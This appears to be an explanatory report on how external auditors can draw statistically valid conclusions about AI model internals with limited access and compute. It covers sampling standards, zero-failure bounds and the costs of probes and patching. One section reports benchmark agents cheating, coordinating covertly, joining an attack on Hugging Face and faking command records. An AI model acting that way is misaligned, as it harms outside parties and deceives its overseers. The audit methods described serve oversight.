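# Statistically Valid Inspection of AI Model Internals by External Auditors with Limited Compute

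## What does an outside auditor of a model's internals have to work with?

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system and reports on it to others, such as a regulator or the public. An external auditor is a person or organization independent of the developer. In most external audits of large models, the auditor only sends the model questions and grades the answers. An audit of model internals also examines the numbers inside the model that produce its answers. The auditor needs the developer's permission for this, and even then can examine only a small fraction of the model's parts, on a small fraction of the inputs it could receive.

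An outside auditor of a model's internals can draw on three fields to decide what to conclude and how confidently. Financial auditors have standards for judging a company's books from a sample of transactions, and survey statisticians have a general theory of sampling. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, have learned something about how much compute their tools need and how often those tools give misleading results. No adopted standard combines the three, so a rule that accountants have used for decades may never have been tested on a neural network.

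### Inside a small network

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 toy classifiers to see how well simulated auditors could measure their bias. Each classifier takes five numbers, one of which marks the group a case belongs to, passes them through three layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and returns a single prediction. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and each connection has a weight, a number learned in training. Each classifier therefore has 5×32 + 32×16 + 16×8 + 8×1 = 808 weights, not counting the constant that each neuron normally adds.

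To process a case, each neuron in the first layer multiplies the five inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations feed the next layer, and so on up to the prediction, which completes a forward pass. The 56 activations in this network change from case to case, while the weights stay the same. A backward pass works back from the output to compute gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each activation or weight would change the output. A component is any part the auditor treats as a unit, such as a neuron, a connection or, in a language model, an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another.

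An auditor could run this toy model on every possible input. If each of its four ordinary features takes ten possible values, there are 20,000 inputs and 1.12 million activations, which a laptop can compute in seconds. The largest model in the same study has 72 billion parameters, and a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces would allow about 10^47 different prompts of just ten pieces. Components also work in combination, and even the toy model has too many combinations to check one by one, since its 56 neurons form 2^56 possible groups, about 72 quadrillion.

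### Estimates and bounds

So the auditor takes a sample. The population is every item the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, and the sampling frame is the list or mechanism the auditor actually samples from. The two can differ. For example, a frame made up of last month's conversation logs leaves out everything users will type next month.

An auditor wants to estimate how often one neuron is active across the toy's population of 20,000 inputs. The auditor draws 200 inputs at random and finds the neuron active on 6 of them, which gives an estimate of 3%. Another sample of 200 might have given 4 or 9, so the auditor also reports a 95% confidence interval, here about 1.1% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals produced this way would contain the true rate.

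If activity in that neuron is a sign of trouble, the auditor mostly wants to know how high the rate could be. An upper confidence bound is calculated by a procedure whose result falls below the true rate only with a stated small probability. For 6 in 200, the 95% upper bound is about 5.8%. An auditor who had decided beforehand to tolerate no more than 5% could not pass this model, even though the estimated rate is 3%. Neither the interval nor the bound accounts for gaps in the sampling frame or an instrument that misreads the neuron. Auditors call the risk of such errors non-sampling risk, and a bigger sample does not reduce it.

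### What the auditor may want to claim

Claims about internals come in three kinds, which need different evidence. A prevalence claim is about how often an internal signal occurs across inputs, like the 3% above. In a language model, the signal might come from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as dishonesty from the activations. Sampling theory applies to these claims almost unchanged if the auditor can define the population of inputs and sample from it at random.

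An effect claim is about how much a component, such as a neuron, contributes to a behaviour. To test one, the auditor runs the model on an input, replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a different input, finishes the forward pass and measures how much the prediction changes. Each input yields one number, and the auditor can compute a confidence interval for the average over a random sample of inputs. That interval applies only to the chosen replacement value and measure of change, because other choices can give a different effect.

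The hardest claims to check are claims of absence, for example that no trigger phrase sets off a hidden behaviour, or that no component switches on when the model recognises a test. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but random draws that turn up nothing can't prove it unless they cover the whole population. Suppose exactly one of the toy's 20,000 inputs sets off something bad. A random sample of 200 misses it 99 times out of 100. After 200 clean draws, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad inputs is still about 1.5%, or nearly 300 inputs. That may be good enough for a claim about prevalence, but it gives little reassurance when an adversary is involved, because somebody who knows the trigger can use it every time, however rare it is among ordinary inputs.

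This is worse for language models, because nobody has a list of all their inputs to sample from. When an auditor looks for a kind of component and finds none, the result looks the same whether the component is absent or the instrument failed to recognise it. Short of a mathematical proof that covers every input at once, the auditor can establish absence outright only by checking everything with a reliable instrument, which is easy for the toy but infeasible for 10^47 prompts.

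### Access, and the other limits

The access a developer grants determines which of these claims an outside auditor can attempt. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses the common division of access into three depths. With black-box access, the evaluator can query the model and see its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access gives full access to activations and gradients. The paper combines these depths with two other things developers limit, information about the model and time, to define three access levels.

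| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, chain of thought, training checkpoints, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data, sampling controls, probabilities of output words, filter responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
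| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and raw output scores, training towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The last column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what that means in practice, and matching the access levels to it is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. The two lower levels give an auditor of internals very little to work with. The paper's general list of grey-box methods includes viewing inner neuron activations, but the AL2 package omits them, and they first appear at AL3. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

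External evaluators have often had less time than even AL1 requires. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week each. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that failed. An evaluation from June 2026 illustrates ordinary access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that returned outputs and the raw chain of thought. METR also had a version with safeguards removed. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. By the definitions above, this is a generous form of black-box access.

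An external auditor has limited access, inputs, compute, time and staff. Goyal and colleagues separately vary how many of the model's layers the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor may make, and how large a probe the auditor can train. On some tasks, more of one could make up for less of another, which matters in the dispute over whether auditors need internals at all. For the claims described earlier, access determines what the auditor can measure, and the supply of inputs limits the sample and the population it can represent. Compute limits the number of forward and backward passes, and methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. Time and staff are easier to overlook, but somebody has to check that the instrument works and read the odd cases by hand. An auditor with access to every activation but only one week may not have time for this work.

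### Assessors inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In autumn 2026, two developers began letting assessors work on their premises.

Anthropic was the first to announce "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The access is for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and it holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. The METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs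 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable, but readers still cannot redo the reasoning. For a statistical finding the loss would be severe, because nobody can recompute a confidence bound without the counts and the sampling method.

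OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication.

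The terms vary a good deal from one pilot to the next. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people work inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

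OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the choice of assessors. The criticism seems fair, but a narrow scope limits sampling less than it might appear to, as long as the assessor can define the population within that scope and draw from all of it. Sampling suffers far more when the developer picks the items.

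### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into target software. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve the intended way, and agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up in a software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

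Goyal and colleagues cite the aftermath as an example of how little authority outside auditors have. By their account, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days, with seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. Goyal and colleagues draw on the investigators' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which confirms each of these points and adds some that make the limits look less severe.

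Two of the three came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. Six of the seven questions closely matched ones on a list METR had drawn up earlier, such as which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the dates in scope, which ended on July 13, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions flagged in the text.

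The investigators had generous access to compute but not to the main model. They used about $400,000 in free credits, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word-pieces) a minute. Their evidence was all text: about 1,300 agent transcripts and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without running the model, nobody could measure its activations or test whether changing the task changed its behaviour.

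The report still illustrates the statistical problems. The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. Because that search selected for participation in the attack, the batch could not be used to estimate what share of agents took part. The later batch of 1,196 transcripts came from a search for any contact with the message board, which is a much better sampling frame. To check its coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 alone supports a figure over 95%, at 95% confidence, only if at most one message fails to match.

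Another, smaller random sample contained 30 agent runs, 9 of which had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. The estimated share is 30%, but the 95% interval is about 15% to 49%.

The tampering figure has no sampling error, because an AI classifier checked the whole set of transcripts. It found that in at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had faked the record of a command they had run. The investigators knew of cases the classifier had missed, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also looked for subtler tampering and found none. Good tampering is hard to see by design, so METR wrote that it "cannot rule out" having missed some, and the evidence could hardly support a stronger claim of absence.

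On July 28, the day before it agreed the seven questions with OpenAI, METR published a description of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier incidents. At OpenAI, the three investigators had most of the transcripts, many with small gaps, and spoke at some length with nine researchers. The main model stayed switched off, and the agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

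## When does a sample support an audit conclusion?

Financial auditors have detailed rules for drawing conclusions from samples. Auditors of listed US companies follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use the international equivalent, ISA 530, in national editions such as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish audit regulator, IAASA. The latest British edition, *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has the same definitions and requirements. Applying these rules to an AI model means reasoning by analogy.

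The closest analogy is what accountants call a test of controls. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment. The auditor samples payments and counts the ones without approval, which are called deviations. Similarly, an auditor of a model might sample inputs and count how often a probe detects signs of dishonesty in the activations. Accountants also run tests of details, which look for errors in the amounts themselves.

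### From the population to the tolerable rate

The auditor begins with the purpose of the test, because it determines which population to sample. An auditor who suspects a company has left purchases out of its books won't find them by sampling the books. AS 2315 suggests sampling from a source where the missing items would appear, such as payments made after the period ended. ISA 530 requires evidence that the population is complete. METR ran a similar check at OpenAI when it drew messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript behind each one.

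An auditor has no complete list of a model's inputs, but could at least check its conversation logs against billing records. The model's parts are easier to list, since an auditor with white-box access can see every neuron and attention head.

Under both standards, the number of possible inputs has almost no effect on the required sample size unless that number is small. A random sample from 10^47 prompts can therefore be as small as one from the toy network's 20,000 inputs. However, the auditor lacks a way to draw prompts at random in the proportions that matter.

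In practice the auditor has to settle for a narrower population, such as last month's logs or a set of generated test conversations. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing generative AI, points out that a failure rate measured on generated conversations holds only for the kinds of conversation the test design produces. Generating more conversations makes the estimate more precise, but a claim about real users needs a separate argument connecting the test to their traffic. If the developer supplies the list to sample from, the auditor also has to consider what the developer may have left out.

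The auditor then defines what counts as a deviation, before seeing any results. This is usually simple for payments, but a probe gives a score at every word, so the auditor must choose a threshold and decide whether one high score in a long answer is enough. Combining several criteria makes false alarms more common. A formula in *ASSERT* implies that ten independent criteria, each raising a false alarm on 1% of clean conversations, would together flag almost 10% of them. A model with nothing wrong would fail any test with a 5% limit on deviations.

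That limit is the tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations the auditor will accept. AS 2315 suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests also provide evidence. Accountants can accept such high rates because a deviation is often harmless. A payment without a signature may still be correct, so errors in the accounts are usually rarer than missing signatures. Accountants also have a measure of materiality, the amount of monetary error that would make the accounts misleading.

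Auditors have no agreed measure of materiality for models. Nobody has established how many suspicious activations correspond to one dishonest answer, or how many dishonest answers a regulator should accept. A 5% failure rate may be fine for a model that sometimes flatters its users but far too high for one that sometimes helps to build weapons, so the auditor has to choose a rate for each claim and defend it. Under AS 2315, the auditor should also examine individually any item for which sampling risk is unacceptable, such as one that could by itself exceed the tolerable error. An accountant finds such items by sorting the ledger by value, but an auditor of a model can't sort prompts by the harm they would cause.

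### Random and haphazard samples

ISA 530 defines sampling as statistical if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results, including the sampling risk. A sample that lacks either feature is non-statistical, whatever its size. The standard permits haphazard selection, in which the auditor follows no structured method but tries to avoid bias, only in non-statistical sampling.

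AS 2315 is looser. For tests of details, it presents haphazard and random-based selection as two ways to obtain a representative sample. For tests of controls, it mentions only random-based selection, as "one means" of obtaining one. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large firms and found that five allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls. Only one of the five said that it required a larger sample in return, and a larger sample doesn't remove bias. *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling*, from ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, notes that the British regulator advocates random sampling.

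A researcher who types in 59 prompts that come to mind has a haphazard sample, and no formula can derive a valid 95% bound from it. If the prompts are listed in a file, drawing a random sample takes one line of code, so auditors of models have little excuse for using any other kind.

An auditor who deliberately searches for problems, by attacking the model or reading its most unusual activations, will often find more than by sampling at random. Those findings don't belong in the estimated rate, but the auditor should weigh them in the overall conclusion, as AS 2315 requires for errors that accountants find outside the sample.

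### Missing items and projection

The auditor will be unable to examine some items in the sample. If a document is lost and no alternative check will do, the auditor must count the item as a deviation under ISA 530, and ordinarily should under AS 2315. Under the American standard, the auditor should also consider why the item was unavailable. For a model, the missing item might be a run that crashed or a transcript that the developer redacted. Counting missing items as deviations seems worth keeping, because a developer could otherwise improve the result by withholding the worst cases. ISA 530 allows a replacement only when the test doesn't apply to the item, as with a cheque that the company properly cancelled. A prompt that a filter blocked before it reached the model might also qualify for replacement.

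Next the auditor projects the sample result to the population. In a test of controls, the deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the rate in the population. In a test of details, the auditor scales up the misstatement found in the sample. In an example from AS 2315, a sample of 50 items from a population of 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatement, so the projected overstatement is $60,000.

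A projected average can hide a high failure rate in a subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers an AI system that fails on 15% of cases in a small subgroup and on 2% of all others, with a limit of 5%. If the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, a random sample of 400 contains about four of them, and the system passes 85% of the time. With 1,600 cases it passes almost every time, because the overall failure rate is below the limit. To give a guarantee for the subgroup, the auditor would need a sample of 31,200, unless they sampled the subgroup more heavily.

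The auditor also has to consider the nature and cause of each deviation. Fraud usually has wider implications than a mistake, and a model that conceals what it is doing should worry an auditor more than one that makes an arithmetic error. The developer will often have an innocent explanation for an odd result, but ISA 530 lets the auditor treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest. Auditors of models could adopt that rule unchanged.

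### The burden of proof

A sample can lead an auditor to conclude that there is no material problem when there is one (incorrect acceptance), or to report a problem that doesn't exist (incorrect rejection). Under ISA 530, auditors are "primarily concerned" with incorrect acceptance. Incorrect rejection normally leads to more testing, which takes time but exposes the mistake. After incorrect acceptance, the auditor stops looking and the public receives a wrong opinion. An auditor with one week at a developer may not have time to correct an incorrect rejection, but the developer has good reason to contest it.

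In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is what the auditor assumes until the data contradict it. If incorrect acceptance is the worse error, the null hypothesis should be that the problem exists, meaning the true failure rate is at or above the tolerable rate. The model passes only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption, which in practice means the upper confidence bound must not exceed the tolerable rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same rule to software that reads financial documents.

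Researchers usually start from the opposite null hypothesis, that nothing is wrong. Suppose an auditor tests ten random inputs, tolerates a 5% failure rate, and reports a problem only if the failures are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reporting a problem would then take at least three failures, so a model that fails on 15% of inputs, three times the limit, would pass 82% of the time. Worse, a smaller sample makes it easier to pass, so an auditor with almost no compute would approve almost everything. The null hypothesis should instead be that the model's failure rate is above the limit. Then the model can't pass even with ten clean results, because they only give an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate.

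### How many clean results are enough?

The required sample size follows from one line of algebra. If a fraction *p* of the population fails, a random item is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent items are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants this to be no greater than the acceptable risk of incorrect acceptance when *p* equals the tolerable rate *t*:

(1 − *t*)^*n* ≤ risk

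Taking logarithms, and remembering that the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − *t*)

With a 5% risk and a 5% tolerable rate, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

| Tolerable rate | Clean items for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 95% confidence in ten claims at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 528 |
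| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

At 95% confidence, the required sample size is close to 3 divided by the tolerable rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. Each tenfold cut in the tolerable rate requires about ten times as many items, so very rare failures soon require other methods. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also derives the figure of 2,995, with a warning that it is not a universal sample size.

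These figures hold only if the auditor finds no failures. With one failure among 59 items, the estimated failure rate is 1.7%, but the upper bound rises from just under 5% to 7.8%. A model that fails on exactly 5% of inputs would produce at most one failure in a sample of that size about 20% of the time, which is four times the risk the auditor meant to take. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs to plan on 93 items from the start, or 124 to allow for two.

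An example in AS 2315 fits this arithmetic. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items has no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low, but with two or more deviations the risk may be unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, so the auditor decides that case by professional judgement. By the formula, the risk with one deviation is about 19%, well above the 5% to 10% that the standard gives as an illustration.

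Testing more items after a failure, and passing the control if the larger sample looks acceptable, raises the risk of wrongly passing it. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues let auditors double the sample and pass the control if they find no further deviations. If auditors start with 59 items and double the sample only after a single failure, the overall risk rises slightly, from 4.8% to 5.6%. The risk is much higher if they keep adding items until the result passes. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same zero-failure bound to audit a detector of AI-written text, notes that an audit that keeps adding items needs a sequential procedure, one designed for repeated looks at the data.

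The items must also be independent. Fifty-nine prompts written from six templates may contain little more information than six prompts, and a bound that treats them as 59 independent items will be tighter than the data justify.

Auditors of model internals usually test many claims at once, perhaps one for each component. Ten separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all ten hold. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) therefore splits the 5% risk into ten parts of 0.5%, which gives the last column of the table. The number of inputs needed grows slowly with the number of claims. For 1,000 neurons and a tolerable rate of 5%, the auditor needs 194 clean inputs, compared with 59 for one neuron. The same inputs can serve all the neurons, because splitting the risk works even when the results are correlated.

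The 95% describes how often the procedure avoids a wrong pass. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (November 2023) instead interprets a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the balance under test is free of material misstatement. A sample alone can't provide that probability, because it also depends on how common bad cases are to begin with. Suppose 90 of 100 models fail on 5% of inputs and the other 10 never fail. If a model passes when it shows no failures on 59 sampled inputs, all 10 sound models would pass, along with about 4 of the others on average, so about 30% of the models that passed would be bad.

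### What audit firms accept

Real audits use fairly small samples. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed gave figures for their tests of controls. Four used confidence levels of 90% or 95%, and the fifth went as low as 60%. Their tolerable deviation rates ran from 5% to 10%, and they normally planned for no deviations. At 90% and 95% confidence, these figures imply samples of 22 to 59 items.

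The range of confidence levels is much wider for tests of details. The seven large firms the FRC reviewed typically wanted 90–95% confidence for the most significant risks, 80–90% for high risks, 70% for medium risks and 33–50% for low risks. The international standards don't set a confidence level.

The firms use a 33% confidence level only where they already consider an error unlikely. Accountants also combine a sample with other evidence. In an appendix to AS 2315, the overall audit risk is the product of four probabilities: that an error arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% overall risk and assumes that an error is certain to arise. If the controls would miss it half the time and the other procedures 30% of the time, the sample's chance of missing it can be as high as 0.05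 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. A rate test with a 5% limit would then need 22 clean items instead of 59.

This reasoning transfers badly to models because multiplying the risks makes sense only if the different checks fail independently. Two probes trained on the same examples may miss the same cases, and so may the developer's own tests. Even in accounting, the FRC found audit teams that had selected too few items because they had overestimated their other evidence, often with no written explanation. AS 2315 cautions that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit includes many related tests. By the same logic, an auditor with one probe and one week shouldn't adopt the low confidence levels that accountants use.

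### Errors that remain in a larger sample

For accountants, non-sampling risk is mostly the risk of choosing an unsuitable test or missing a visible error. According to AS 2315, they can make it negligible through adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct. An amendment to that paragraph, effective December 15, 2026, only removes a reference to a standard that the board is withdrawing (PCAOB, 2024).

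The optimism is reasonable for payments, since most accountants can tell whether a signature is missing. With a neural network, it is uncertain whether the instrument reliably detects bad cases. If a probe catches only half of them, 59 clean readings limit the true rate to about 10%, not 5%. If the share it catches is unknown, the readings set no limit. An auditor of internals therefore needs evidence of what share of bad cases the instrument catches before relying on the sample sizes above.

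### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants describe the strength of a whole audit in words. In a full audit they give reasonable assurance, which under the PCAOB's *AS 1101* means reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to "an appropriately low level". The board elsewhere describes it as high but not absolute. Limited assurance is weaker and takes less work. Accountants usually express it by stating that they found nothing to suggest a material problem.

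*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on this model. They are meant for audits of a whole company, including its security and management. The dates and costs are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with chain of thought and output scores | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
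| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, to all models | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployments, with tamper-evident logs | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and at AAL-3, the auditor can examine any area of concern. An AAL-4 audit should detect deliberate deception.

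The AAL definitions contain no sample size, tolerable rate or confidence percentage. They describe an AAL-3 conclusion as "highly likely to be true". At AAL-2, auditors "assume sampled areas are representative", although random selection would give them a reason to believe it. The levels also tie depth of access to length of engagement, so none of them fits an auditor who receives every activation in a two-week engagement.

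The lack of numbers is partly understandable, because much of what the levels cover, such as a company's safety culture, has no failure rate to measure. The financial standards don't fix these numbers either, but most of the large accounting firms in the FRC's review built their methods on the same American guide, which contains tables of sample sizes. Auditors of models have no such guide, so two of them could work at the same level while one examines 20 inputs and the other 20,000.

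The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that, in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditor "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is the weak kind of result described earlier, a failure to reject the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Its value depends on how likely the tests were to detect this capability if the system had it, which the conclusion omits.

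A figure of 0% also means little without its context. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. One OpenAI result is for repeated attempts at a single task, while one Anthropic result is a count of tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. For Google's Gemini, the number of attempts per task varies from 5 to 30. Auditors cannot use any of these counts directly in the zero-failure formula as if it were a number of independent random trials.

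## What does each way of inspecting a model cost?

At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 1%, an auditor needs 299 clean inputs. Running a probe on them takes 299 forward passes, or a couple of minutes even on a fairly large model. But replacing the activation of every neuron at every position, one at a time, can take more than half as much compute for a single prompt as training the model did.

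Most methods require some computation once, such as training a probe, and more for each further input or component. An auditor can estimate both by counting about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word-piece in a forward pass, and about four in a backward pass. The running example is DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The model is old, but its dimensions are public, which is rarely true of current frontier models. A forward pass on a prompt of 1,024 word-pieces takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,024, or about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. The times below assume a single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre GPU. That chip would finish the forward pass in about a third of a second.

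### Probes and layer read-outs

The simplest probe multiplies each activation at one point in the model by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A layer of Chinchilla outputs 8,192 numbers at each position in the text, so the probe has 8,192 weights and one constant. To train it, the auditor runs the model once on each labelled example, saves the activations and fits the weights. Applying it takes about 16,000 operations per word-piece, compared with 140 billion for the forward pass, so it adds almost no computation when the auditor is already running the model on an input.

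Labelling takes the most work. Someone has to produce examples in which the model is dishonest and similar ones in which it isn't. The auditor also needs a separate set of bad cases to measure what share the probe catches. By the zero-failure formula, catching all 29 of 29 cases would support a claim that the probe misses at most 10%, if those cases are a random sample of the ones that matter. For a rare behaviour, finding 29 real cases could take longer than the rest of the audit.

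Training many probes can also take a lot of compute. For one set of probing tests, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 75 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip to collect activations and several thousand processor-hours to train the probes.

The logit lens is another method that takes little compute. A language model's last step converts its final activations into a probability for every word-piece in its vocabulary. The auditor can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This needs no training, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, reading all 80 layers at every position adds about half the compute of a forward pass. Early layers often give nonsense because their activations aren't yet in the form the conversion requires. The tuned lens, a variant, adds a small trained correction for each layer. Results from either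 lens can suggest that a model had computed an answer before writing it, but can't establish that the later layers used that information.

### Patching one component at a time

The auditor can test an effect claim with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three forward passes per experiment: one on the original prompt, one on an altered prompt that should lead to a different answer, and one on the original prompt with the activation replaced. The auditor can reuse the first two passes for every component, so each additional component takes one more forward pass per pair of prompts. Patching requires permission to overwrite activations, which a developer might refuse even if it lets the auditor read them.

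Most of the one-time work is designing the prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and measures how much more probable "are" is than "is" as the next word. Grammar makes such pairs easy to write, but it is much harder to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model has a reason to deceive.

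Researchers often want to know about connections as well as components, because a circuit consists of both. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give the cost of testing every connection exactly:

forward passes = 2 × connections × inputs

The factor of two covers one patched run and one clean run per test, so reusing the clean runs would save nearly half the forward passes. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, treating attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the components. With 1,000 prompt pairs, the formula gives about 65 million forward passes. Each component receives the output of every earlier component, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of connections.

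The compute needed for exact patching has limited research even on small models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, left exact patching out of two of their three comparisons because it took too much compute on GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for only one task on that model. ACDC, an automated search, tests connections by removing them one by one and keeps those that matter. It needs a forward pass for each element it patches, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls impractical for large models.

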